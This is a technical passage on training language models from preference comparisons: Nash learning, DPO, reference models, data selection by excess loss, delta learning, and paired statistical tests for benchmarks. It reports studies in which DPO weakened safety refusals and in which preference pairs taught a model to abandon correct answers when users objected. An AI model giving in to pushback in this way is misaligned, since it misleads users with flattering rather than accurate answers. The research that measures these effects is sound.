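All these contests are easiest to interpret when the judgments reflect a single scale of quality, but circular preferences don't fit on such a scale. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three answers and three groups of people. One group prefers B to A, another prefers A to C, and the third prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups are equally large, B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each in two thirds of choices, although no one person's preferences are circular.

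A reward model works badly here. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, at 30.3% of people against 34.8% each, A gets the highest score, and a policy trained to maximise the score always answers A, although B would beat A 65% of the time. If the first group is slightly larger, the trained policy always answers B.

Christiano's Arbital essay on optimising with comparisons proposes to treat the comparison as a game. Two players each choose an answer, and the judge's preference decides who wins. Training a model against samples from itself, with the opponent's side held fixed in each update, leads to the minimax equilibrium of this game if it converges at all. At a minimax equilibrium, each player's strategy gives the best result that it can guarantee against any opponent. Munos and colleagues turned this idea into a training method for language models. They look for the policy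 π that maximises

the minimum over all opponents π′ of P(π beats π′).

*Nash learning* takes its name from the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls a policy at this equilibrium a von Neumann winner. In the example with unequal groups, this policy answers A and B 34.8% of the time each and C 30.3%. A small change in the size of the groups changes these shares only slightly.

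The equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy. Unlike the reward model, it also doesn't depend on which other candidates the developer included. In the earlier example, where 60% of judges rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, the equilibrium policy always answers A, with or without C, because A beats each alternative 60% of the time.

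That example also shows a limit of the guarantee. Forty percent of judges rank A last and nobody ranks B last, so B may be the better compromise. Even if A contained advice that harmed those 40%, it would still win, because the result depends on how many people prefer an answer and not on how much it matters to them. A policy can also win half of its comparisons when all the available answers are bad. And when the equilibrium is a mixture, the guarantee applies to the average over many samples, so a user in the circular example may receive answer A even though most people prefer B.

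Christiano is more optimistic about the equilibrium. He argues that no alternative reliably outperforms an action in the equilibrium, because each alternative does worse than that action against some plausible rival. He considers this good enough for most of the uses he has in mind, even if the judge reports only which response won.

In practice, developers also penalise departures from a reference model, which changes the guarantee. Let D(π) be the average log-ratio between the policy's probabilities and the reference model's, and τ the strength of the penalty. The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, because, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, the penalty makes the payoff strictly concave in one player's policy and strictly convex in the other's. From the definition of the equilibrium policy π\*, it follows that

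P(π\* beats π′) ≥ 1/2 + τD(π\*) − τD(π′).

On average, π\* beats any opponent that stays closer to the reference model than it does, but an opponent that moves much further away may win more than half the time.

With circular preferences, a policy that mostly answers A learns to answer B, then C, then A again, instead of reaching the equilibrium. To avoid this, Munos and colleagues introduce Nash-MD, which compares the policy with a mixture of itself and the reference model. They prove that Nash-MD converges to the penalised equilibrium if it can set the probability of every response separately, which is impossible for a real language model. Their practical version uses P − 1/2 as the reward, before the penalty. P defines the goal, and the 1/2 is a baseline that only reduces noise.

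They tested several versions on summaries of online posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. One policy, trained only to beat the starting model, did so 94.3% of the time. A policy trained on an ordinary reward model beat the starting model 99.0% of the time and won 85.2% of its comparisons with the first policy. Under Bradley–Terry, win rates of 94.3% and 99.0% against the same opponent correspond to leads of 2.8 and 4.6 points, and the difference of 1.8 points predicts that the stronger policy wins 86% of the time, so circular preferences aren't needed to explain the result. Once a policy wins nearly every comparison with a fixed opponent, further improvement hardly changes its reward, even if a large improvement is still possible.

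The best results came from Nash-MD with a small share of the starting model mixed into the opponent. With a share of one eighth, it beat the policy trained on the reward model 59.8% of the time and a policy trained purely against itself 59.2% of the time. Munos and colleagues don't claim their method is superior, because they didn't tune any of the methods carefully and the reward and preference models may have differed in quality.

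## Using a reference model inside the training loss

The contests in the previous section need a judge for every comparison. A frozen language model is easier to use as a reference, because it assigns a probability to any text. Developers subtract its log-probability when they train directly on comparisons, and subtract its loss when they choose training data. They also pair one model's answers with a weaker model's, so that the policy learns from the difference.

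### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on comparisons without reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the penalised objective given earlier, which is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)),

where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to response y. Now define another policy,

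π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(x, y)/β) ÷ Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) + β log Z(x).

Putting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β × average of log(π(y) ÷ π\*(y)).

That average is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. The equation for r therefore expresses any reward in terms of the best policy for that reward.

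Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is part of both. It cancels, and the loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l is

−log σ(β log(π(y_w) ÷ π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l) ÷ π_ref(y_l))).

Like other rewards learned from comparisons, the log-ratio does not measure how good an answer is in absolute terms. If all the answers to a prompt are equally good, the log-ratio is zero for every one of them, and it is also zero if they are all equally dangerous.

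Subtracting the reference model's log-probability from the policy's mainly cancels the effect of length. Suppose the preferred answer is long and has a log-probability of −400, while the rejected one is short and has −100. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios start at zero despite the 300-point difference. If training moves the two log-probabilities to −396 and −101, the log-ratios become +4 and −1.

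The reference model's probabilities don't change during training, so they affect only the weight of each pair in the update:

β × σ(reward of y_l − reward of y_w) × (∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)).

At the start of training, every pair has a weight of β/2. Without the reference model, and with β = 0.1, the σ term would be almost 1 for the pair above and almost 0 for a pair whose preferred answer was the short one, so training would nearly ignore the second pair.

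### When both answers become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so very different policies can have the same loss. The table shows an invented example with β = 1.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.69 |
| Policy A | 60% | 6% | 34% | 0.18 |
| Policy B | 20% | 2% | 78% | 0.18 |

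Policy B has made the preferred answer half as likely as before. Most of the policy's probability has moved to answers that annotators never compared.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement* and trace it to pairs in which the two answers are similar. In their simplest experiment, they trained a model on one prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". With OLMo-1B, a small open model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

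A toy version of their analysis shows how this can happen. A model scores each word by taking the dot product of its internal state and a list of numbers for that word. Suppose each list has one entry for negation and one for emphasis: (1, 1) for "No", (1, 3) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes". DPO moves the internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0, −2). The negation entry cancels because it is the same for both words. A step of (0, −2) changes the score of "No" by −2, of "Never" by −6 and of "Yes" by 0. "No" gains on "Never" as intended, but "Yes" gains relative to both.

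The same cancellation can damage safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each answer every unsafe prompt twice, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. The models already refused often, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training separately on pairs in which both answers complied also lowered the refusal rate.

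Razin and colleagues find the harmful pairs by scoring how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a loss term that rewards imitating the preferred answer also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less.

This filter is less useful for general chat data, where the probability often moves to answers that are just as good. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate was 9.4% after DPO on all the pairs, 8.1% when the filter kept 90% of them, and 6.2% when it kept half.

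Pang and colleagues' method uses DPO on pairs whose scores clearly differ, then trains the model to imitate the preferred answer in the pairs with the closest scores. It reached 14.4% on the same test. On Arena-Hard, however, it scored 16.6%, below ordinary DPO's 20.4%. Imitation avoids displacement because it directly raises the preferred answer's probability, without subtracting anything.

### The drift penalty restrains the policy

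The penalty −β log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) in reinforcement learning moves the best policy from the response with the highest reward to the mixture π\*. It resembles a baseline because it also subtracts something that depends on the reference model, but a baseline leaves the best policy unchanged.

The penalty also does not cancel noise. If the reward model overrates one response by 1 point, the odds of that response against any other in π\* are too high by a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1, 7.4 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A stronger penalty reduces this error, but it reduces the effect of a real 1-point advantage by the same factor.

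Rafailov and colleagues give two other reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by stopping the policy from settling on a single high-reward answer. A developer therefore needs the penalty more when the policy can easily find responses that the reward model overrates.

Some recent training runs omit the penalty for diverging from the reference model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes reinforcement learning without this penalty and reports no resulting over-optimisation or instability. The rewards came from programs that check mathematics, code and instructions, and from a judge for general chat. This mixture seems to have mattered. When the researchers trained only on precise instructions, performance on that task rose while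 AlpacaEval scores fell, but training on the full mixture kept both high. Several different rewards can restrain a policy much as a penalty does, because a response that exploits one of them gains nothing from the others.

### Changing or removing the reference model

A different reference model leads to a different policy even if the rewards stay the same, because the policy keeps the reference model's tendencies wherever the rewards don't outweigh them. Suppose the rewards multiply the odds of a safe answer against a harmful one by 9. If the reference model gives the harmful answer 10% of the time, the best policy gives it 1.2% of the time. With a reference model that gives it 0.1% of the time, that rate falls to 0.01%.

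Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference model altogether. SimPO's reward for a response is

β × log π(y) ÷ number of tokens in y,

and the loss requires the preferred response to lead by a fixed margin. One motive was a mismatch in DPO. A preferred response can have the higher log-ratio and still be less likely than the rejected one, because the log-ratio measures only the change since the start of training. Among the training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by log-ratio, almost half had a preferred response with the lower average log-probability per token.

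The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two versions of Mistral-7B.

| Method | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with a margin of zero | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without division by length | 11.9% | 19.1% |

In the last row, which uses neither a reference model nor division by length, the results are worse than DPO's and the model produces long, repetitive text. Meng and colleagues also measured the correlation between a response's average log-probability and its length. It was 0.82 without division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes part of the effect of length, and dividing by length removes more.

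SimPO's lead over DPO is less certain than these figures suggest. Pang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge the models that the SimPO team had released, and DPO scored higher for both base models, at 9.4% against 6.8% for Llama-3-8B and 5.1% against 4.3% for Mistral-7B. SimPO kept its lead only for the instruction-tuned Llama model, at 24.7% against 19.5%. Removing the reference model still cuts running time by about 20% and memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but they warn that a policy with nothing to keep it near its starting point could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

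A known reference model can also reduce noise in the strict statistical sense. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, assume that the reference model wrote the responses that people compared. They first train a more flexible auxiliary model to predict people's choices. The main model then minimises

loss on the labelled pairs − predicted loss on the same pairs + average predicted loss on new pairs from the reference model.

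The auxiliary model supplies the predictions, so the new pairs need no human labels. The last two terms have the same average, so together they change only the noise. They form a control variate, like the partial subtraction described earlier, with b = 1.

Ye and colleagues prove that this reduces variance when the main model is too simple to describe people's preferences. Such a model fits some pairs at the expense of others, so its parameters depend on which pairs were sampled. If the main model can describe the preferences exactly, the same parameters are best for every pair, and the correction does not help when there is enough data. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the method's responses won 77% to 81% of comparisons against baseline methods.

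### Excess loss for choosing training data

A reference model can also help decide which texts to train on. A language model's loss on a text is the negative log of the probability that it gives the text, so surprising texts have a high loss. A developer who looks for texts with the most left to learn might choose those with the highest loss, but random text is also surprising and teaches nothing. The *excess loss* subtracts a reference model's loss on the same text:

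excess loss = policy's loss − reference model's loss.

This is the log-ratio from DPO with its sign reversed.

| Text | Policy's loss | Reference model's loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| A learnable fact | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| A sentence the policy already knows | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Ranking by excess loss instead of plain loss moves the fact ahead of the digits, because the reference model's low loss on the fact shows that a model can learn to predict it.

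Sören Mindermann and colleagues introduced this rule in 2022 under the name RHO-LOSS. They trained a small reference model on held-out data, then repeatedly drew a large batch of examples and trained the main model only on those with the highest excess loss. On Clothing-1M, a noisy set of web images, this method took 18 times fewer steps than ordinary training.

Later methods changed the unit of selection. DoReMi (Xie et al., 2023) uses excess loss to decide how much text to take from each source, such as books or web pages. Rho-1 (Lin et al., 2024) selects individual tokens, so training can use a sentence but skip a random product code inside it. JEST (2024) applies the idea to whole batches of images and captions. CoLoR-Filter (2024) compares the losses of two frozen models, one of them fine-tuned on text like that of the intended task, so it can score the whole dataset before the main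 training run begins.

In all these methods, the reference model's training data determine what counts as learnable. If those data include nothing about the fact's subject, the reference model's loss on the fact might be 1.9. The excess loss is then 0.1, the same as for the random digits, and the developer discards the fact as noise. If the data include the digits and the reference model has memorised them, its loss on them might be 0.2. Their excess loss is then 4.8, and they go to the top of the list. Mindermann and colleagues trained the reference model on separate data to avoid this second error.

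The calculation doesn't measure truth either. A reference model trained on forum posts that repeat a false claim predicts the claim easily, so the claim looks as learnable as a fact. Some developers use this property on purpose by training the reference model on a small, carefully chosen collection, so that the selected data resemble it. Any subject missing from the collection tends to disappear from the selected data too.

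### Learning from the gap between two weak models

Frozen models can also write both answers in a training pair. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* whether two weak answers can improve a stronger model if one is better than the other. They began with the number of bold headings in a response, which is easy to measure. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct produced an average of 5.9 per response.

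| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one response with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation reduced the model's use of headings towards the level in the examples. DPO increased it far beyond that level, until the model made nearly every word a heading. The pairs favoured more headings, but the number three had cancelled in the comparison, so nothing in the data marked where to stop.

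Geng and colleagues then applied the method to general ability. They treated a small model's responses as preferred and those of an even smaller model from the same family as rejected, without using a judge. The policy was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had not yet been trained on comparisons. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks.

| Source of the pairs | Score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Policy's score after DPO |
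|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Many strong models, with GPT-4o as judge | – | 63.0 |

The policy improved even when the preferred answers came from a model that scored 11 points lower. In a related experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with an average of 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Training it to imitate weak preferred answers lowered that average to 56.1, while DPO on pairs with the same preferred answers raised it to 64.5.

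Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a proof for a simple linear classifier. Write α for how closely a model points in the correct direction, with 1 for a perfect match. Training on the difference between a better teacher and a worse one gives a useful signal of

(α of better teacher − α of worse teacher) × (1 − α² of student).

The signal depends on the gap between the teachers, even when both are weak. If the gap is 0.2, the signal is 0.15 for a student with an α of 0.5 and about 0.02 for a student with an α of 0.95. The signal must outweigh any part of the teachers' difference that reinforces the student's existing errors. In a model with very many dimensions, the teachers' difference rarely lines up with those errors by chance.

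The gap in quality between the two answers can also be too small. Geng and colleagues tested all 21 pairs of models from the Qwen 2.5 family. The policy's score generally rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a 5-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the policy worse. Both models' answers lost probability during training, and both were much better than what the policy could write, so likelihood displacement probably pushed the policy away from good behaviour.

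*Olmo 3* reports a large-scale use of the method. For each prompt, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. DPO on these pairs raised a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint's average score from 70.3 to 72.9, while imitating the preferred answers lowered it to 64.5, even though Qwen3-32B itself scored 83.2. The Olmo researchers suspect that the checkpoint had already trained on better examples, which left little to gain from imitation. With DPO, the score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition rose from 58.8 to 66.3, but the score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

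### What else differs between the two models

In the Interconnects newsletter post *Olmo 3*, the developers attribute the strong gains to the very consistent difference between the two Qwen models. But the subtraction preserves every consistent difference, including those unrelated to quality.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how far a matter of style can predict which answer is preferred. If the larger model uses some feature, such as bullet points, with probability p and the smaller model with probability q, a classifier that sees only this feature picks the preferred answer with accuracy

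1/2 + |p − q| ÷ 2.

If 80% of the larger model's answers and 30% of the smaller model's contain bullet points, the accuracy is 75%. Collecting more pairs doesn't lower it. Averages can also hide the problem. If the larger model uses more bullet points in mathematics and the smaller one uses more in programming, the two effects may cancel over the whole dataset. But a policy can tell mathematics from programming and learn a separate shortcut for each.

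Curci and colleagues tested the consequences using a dataset with answers from many models and an AI judge's choices among them. They replaced the answers with those of a single pair of models and used no judge. Training on the original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's score by 4.8 points on average, while training on the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1. Six other models also did worse with answers from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B than with the original data. Having more models write the answers, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the models tested.

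These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched two judged datasets with a single pair. One difference is that some of Curci and colleagues' pairs, such as Gemma 2 27B over Gemma 2 9B, were far stronger than the model they trained, and Geng and colleagues also saw harm in that situation. That can't explain all the failures, since the pairs with Qwen3-0.6B included a weak model. A developer should therefore compare a single pair with a mixed pool before relying on the pair alone. A pool is not a complete remedy, because Curci and colleagues' proof that it removes stylistic shortcuts assumes a judge that ignores style, and the judges Tripathi and colleagues tested often didn't.

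Harmful traits can pass to the policy in the same way. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They used 1,000 factual questions that every model had answered correctly, and followed each answer with one of 11 objections, such as "That's wrong!" The rate for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model rose from 12% to 32% during DPO.

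Most of this increase came from the pairs written by Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's answers became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. This shows that the direction of the comparison caused the change, although swapping is not a cure because it trains the policy towards weaker answers. Across 15 models trained on different pairs, the log of the ratio between the rates of the two models that wrote each pair explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

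The training data contained almost no warning signs. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. A search found 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and the model did not abandon a correct answer in any of them. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect. Training the model only to imitate the preferred answers produced less than half of the increase. A developer who uses this method should therefore test both writers for unwanted traits before generating any pairs, because those traits may not be visible in the pairs.

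### Pairs that are both good or both bad

If a model learns mostly from the gap between two answers, their absolute quality should matter less. Pang and colleagues tested this with 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs of high-scoring answers and 2,000 pairs of low-scoring answers. The two answers in each pair had the same score, so there was no measured gap. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO.

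| Model and pairs | Adjusted for length | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before DPO | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, both answers good | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, both answers bad | 2.9% | 7.6% |
| Mistral-7B, before DPO | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B, both answers good | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Mistral-7B, both answers bad | 3.3% | 1.9% |

Pang and colleagues conclude that absolute quality has a slight positive effect, much weaker than that of the gap. Their results don't support even a slight effect, because good pairs did better for Mistral but bad pairs did better for Llama. The differences could also be due to chance. With 805 questions, the standard error of the difference in unadjusted win rates is about 1.3 points for Llama and 0.7 for Mistral, larger than the observed differences of 1.2 and 0.5. Pang and colleagues report standard errors only for their main experiments.

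The two answers in each pair have equal scores, so the labels "preferred" and "rejected" are close to arbitrary. This also means the experiment can't show whether training on good pairs helps more than training on bad ones when one answer is actually better than the other. Geng and colleagues' results are more informative on that point. They found that better preferred answers helped until they were about as good as the policy's own, and further improvements added little.

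## Comparing models in evaluations

After training, a developer has to find out whether the new model is better than the old one. By the variance formula above, giving both models the same questions reduces the noise in the comparison whenever their scores rise and fall together. Much of the remaining noise comes from the models themselves, because a language model can answer a question correctly on one try and get it wrong on the next.

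### Question noise and answer noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the noise in a benchmark score into two parts. *Question noise* arises because a benchmark contains only a sample of the questions that matter to the developer, and another sample might have been easier. *Answer noise* arises because the model draws its answers at random. If a model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ, and p is the average of these probabilities, the variance of one right-or-wrong score is

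p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The first term on the right is the question noise and the second is the answer noise.

Suppose two equally good models both have an 85% chance of success on one half of the questions and a 15% chance on the other half. Each model's score on a randomly chosen question then has a variance of 0.25, of which 0.1225 is question noise and 0.1275 is answer noise. If the models answer different questions, the difference between their scores has a variance of 0.5. Averaging many answers to each question would remove the answer noise and leave 0.245. If the models answer the same question once each, the question noise cancels, leaving 0.255. Getting the variance close to zero requires both using the same questions and averaging many answers to each.

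Dividing the variance by the number of questions and taking the square root gives the standard error of the measured difference. By convention, a difference is significant (p < 0.05) if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, the variances of 0.5, 0.245 and 0.255 give thresholds of 10.8, 7.6 and 7.7 points. These nearly match Wang's figures for an accuracy of 50%.

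| Test on HumanEval | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 6% | 11 points |
| Different questions, averaged answers | 4% | 8 points |
| Same questions | 4% | 8 points |
| Same questions, averaged answers | 1–2% | 2–4 points |

The last row is above zero because real models differ in which questions they tend to get wrong. The thresholds are also lower than the differences a developer can reliably detect. A true difference of exactly 11 points would pass the 11-point threshold only half the time. To be detected in 80% of tests, a true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 15 points in the first row and 3 to 6 in the last.

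Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired comparison of the scores showed no meaningful difference. Pairing the scores by question gave a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7, which is not quite significant. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score to 3.5, which chance would produce about once in 2,000 tests. The standard error from answer noise was about six times that from question noise, so averaging five results should roughly double the z-score, as it did. However, the conclusion applies to five successive versions of each model rather than to one particular version.

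Some developers run a benchmark several times and report the spread of the scores. Every run uses the same questions, so the spread contains only answer noise. Wang criticises the developers of Terminal-Bench, which has fewer than 100 tasks, for basing their error bars on this spread. If one model always gets the same 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another always gets the same 52 right, repeated runs show no spread, but a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse their order. Question noise is irrelevant only if the goal is to do well on those particular questions, as with a published list of questions for a driving test.

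The average score may not measure what the developer needs, however. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 10% chance of solving each problem, while model B always solves half of them and never solves the rest. B averages 50% and A averages 10%. But if a program can check the answers and the developer can run many attempts, A eventually solves every problem and B still solves half. With enough answers per question, even a difference of a tenth of a point becomes statistically significant, so a developer should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter.

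People who read a leaderboard usually see only the average scores. For them, Wang offers a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is about

√(p(1 − p) ÷ number of questions).

On a 500-question benchmark where two models score around 80%, a gap of less than 3.5 points could easily be due to chance. This rule of thumb comes from benchmarks with right and wrong answers, and it works less well on multiple-choice tests when models score little better than guessing.

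### A paired test by hand

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 200 questions once.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 110 | 26 |
| A wrong | 10 | 54 |

A scores 136 out of 200 (68%) and B scores 120 (60%). Treating the scores as if they came from different questions gives a standard error of

√((0.68 × 0.32 + 0.60 × 0.40) ÷ 200) = 4.8 points.

The 8-point lead is then only 1.7 standard errors.

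The paired test, known as the sign test, uses only the 36 questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be like a coin toss, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √36 = 6. The actual difference is 26 − 10 = 16, so

z = 16 ÷ 6 = 2.7.

An exact calculation with coin tosses gives p = 0.011. The same answers that looked inconclusive are now good evidence that A is better.

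The 54 questions that both models got wrong don't affect the z-score, which would be the same if both models had answered all 54 correctly. The developer should therefore also report the two accuracies. If each model answers every question several times, the developer can take the difference between the two models' average scores on each question. The z-score is then the mean of these differences divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions.

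### Sharing the random numbers

Averaging reduces answer noise but requires more answers. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) reduce it with *coupled generation*, in which both models use the same random numbers to choose tokens. A common way to choose the next token is to add a separate random number to the log-probability of each possible token and pick the token with the highest total. If two identical models shared these numbers, they would produce identical answers, and similar models would often agree.

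For example, one model might answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and another 70% of the time. Coupling works as if a single random number between 0 and 1 decided both answers, and each model answered correctly when the number was below its probability of being correct. The models then differ only when the number falls between 0.6 and 0.7, which happens 10% of the time. The variance of the difference is 0.09, compared with 0.45 for independent answers. The average difference is 10 percentage points either way, so the developer can estimate it equally precisely with a fifth of the samples.

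The savings in real tests were smaller. Coupled generation needed 40% fewer samples to estimate the gap between Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on college computer science questions to within about 3.4 points. The saving reached 75% for more similar models and disappeared for very different ones. The method takes no extra computation, but the models must use the same set of tokens, and the evaluator needs access to their next-token probabilities. It therefore suits a developer comparing versions of one model.

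Coupling can't change the difference between two models' average scores, because each model still gives every answer with the same probability as before. But it can change win rates, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues show with three models and two prompts. Each prompt has two possible answers, and everyone prefers the same one. The win rates in the table are averages over both opponents and both prompts, and ties count as zero.

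| | Gives the better answer to prompt 1 | Gives the better answer to prompt 2 | Win rate, independent | Win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| Model 2 | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| Model 3 | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Model 1 ranks last when answers are generated independently and first when they are coupled. If two models give the better answer with probabilities p and p′, the first wins with probability p(1 − p′) when the answers are independent. When they are coupled, it wins with probability p − p′ if p is larger and never wins otherwise. Independent generation therefore adds wins that are due to chance. On prompt 2, models 2 and 3 each beat the other 9% to 10% of the time, although their abilities there are almost equal. These wins raise both models' averages because losses are not subtracted. Model 1 never fails on prompt 2, but it ties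 whenever its opponent also succeeds, and ties add nothing to its average.

More data can't settle the disagreement, because the two procedures measure different quantities. In this example, the way ties are counted causes the reversal. If a tie counts as half a win, both procedures rank the models 1, 3, 2, which is also the order of their average chances of giving the better answer (70%, 69.5% and 69%). Even with half-credit for ties, the two procedures can still give different win rates when answers have more than two levels of quality.

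The effect was milder with real models. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the answers of six Llama models to 500 questions from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. With independent answers, an 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed version of it had win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%, too close to separate. With coupled answers, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original ranked higher. The order of the other four models stayed the same.

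### Ranking many models against one anchor

The number of pairs to compare grows much faster than the number of models, and 22 models already form 231 pairs. Benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval therefore compare every model with one *anchor model* and rank the models by their win rates against it. For 22 models, including the anchor, this takes only 21 pairings.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the ranking depends on the anchor. Five open-weight judges compared all 231 pairs of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, making 866,250 comparisons. The researchers then used each model in turn as the anchor and compared the resulting ranking with the one from all pairs and with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena. The table shows some of the results for the judge DeepSeek-V3, measured by Kendall's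 correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Anchor | Correlation with the all-pairs ranking | Correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |
| Average of all 22 | 0.901 | 0.480 |

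The correlation with the all-pairs ranking was highest for anchors in the middle of the ranking and lowest for those at either end. The worst anchor by both measures was o3, the strongest model in the set. With o3 as the anchor, 21 of the 231 pairs came out in the opposite order from the all-pairs ranking, compared with 5 when Gemma 3 27B was the anchor.

A very strong anchor hides the differences between the other models because they all lose to it, just as a policy in training loses every comparison with a very strong reference answer. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all 21 opponents, so those prompts did little to rank them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt *informative* about two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the anchor. The judge used a five-point scale from a clear loss to a clear win. On average, 45% of prompts were informative about a pair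 with o3 as the anchor, and 61% with o3 Mini, the best anchor by this measure. If the judge reported only wins and losses, the share could hardly exceed one half even with an ideal anchor, because an anchor can separate two models only when its answer is better than one model's and worse than the other's.

Uninformative prompts raise the number of prompts needed to tell two models apart. The next table gives Don-Yehiya and colleagues' estimates for a one-sided sign test that detects a real difference 80% of the time.

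| Better model's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total prompts if 61% are informative | Total prompts if 45% are informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
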